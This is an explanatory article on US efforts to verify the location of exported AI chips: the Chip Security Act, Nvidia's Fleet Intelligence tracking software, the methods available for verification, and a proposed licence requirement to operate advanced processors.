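Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced a version there on 15 May. Under the bill, advanced AI chips would need a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and manufacturers would have to tell the government about suspected diversion. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

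According to CSIS, the original bill deferred stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until the government had studied whether they were feasible. It also required the Commerce Department to ensure that the mechanism did not create new security weaknesses. CSIS criticised the draft for not explaining what would happen if owners faked the signals.

Industry groups opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and the technology group TechNet told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were burdensome, and asked for a full technical feasibility review first. The bill gave the industry 180 days to comply, whereas a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years. But according to Transformer, Petrie observed that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a firmware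 update could be ready in as little as six months.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, objects that trade associations want proof that the method works globally before anyone may deploy it globally. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm this account, according to Infobae.

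The critics are right that software checks are not secure against a skilled owner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes this but argues that the checks would still deter smuggling for large data centres, where someone would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Deterrence is a reasonable standard for a measure aimed at smugglers, but it depends on nobody selling a simple program that fakes every chip's answers to the checks.

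The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. According to Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, it allows three methods: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Signals are the hardest to evade. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that they were also the cheapest. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to every site while one landmark can check thousands of chips. Inspections remain useful for checking chips that owners keep off outside networks. Sworn statements are much weaker, since a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to tell the truth.

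By November, the Senate had added the bill to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. It was not yet law as of 5 December, but Congress has passed the defence act every year for half a century.

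### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had meanwhile developed its own location tool, called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reports that it estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that data-centre operators install to monitor the temperature, power use and errors of their chips. The software sends this information to Nvidia's online service. It can read data from the chips but cannot change their settings. Nvidia also planned to publish the source code so customers could see what the software collects.

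The service became generally available in May 2026. It works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Reports from Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 therefore lack the strongest protection against forgery.

An optional tool does little against smuggling, because a smuggler will not install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool would let them show American export officials which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

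Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips. If all were Blackwells, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, roughly 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The company has also not disclosed any penalties for customers who ignore the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The rule applies only to neoclouds, which leaves out other buyers, including shell companies with no plans to open a data centre.

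Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, which is why the Commerce Department's November rule covers remote access separately. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also distinguishes checking a chip's location from checking who has access to it.

### From tracking to licensing

Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would disable a smuggled chip. If a chip failed to respond, or responded from the wrong country, officials could only investigate the buyer and stop further deliveries. Tracking therefore deters companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia far more than it deters a buyer who needs only one shipment.

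Infobae reports that Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would verify its licence before connecting. The authoriser could then act on location checks by refusing to renew the licence of a chip that had gone missing.

This would also be the kind of control that Nvidia rejected in August 2025. A network fault that keeps a chip from reaching a landmark might cause its owner some paperwork under the Chip Security Act, but under an operating licence it could eventually stop the owner's work. Foster's bill would have to specify how long a chip may run without contact and who may refuse to renew its licence. If one American agency held the only signing key, foreign buyers would depend on that agency for as long as they used the chips.
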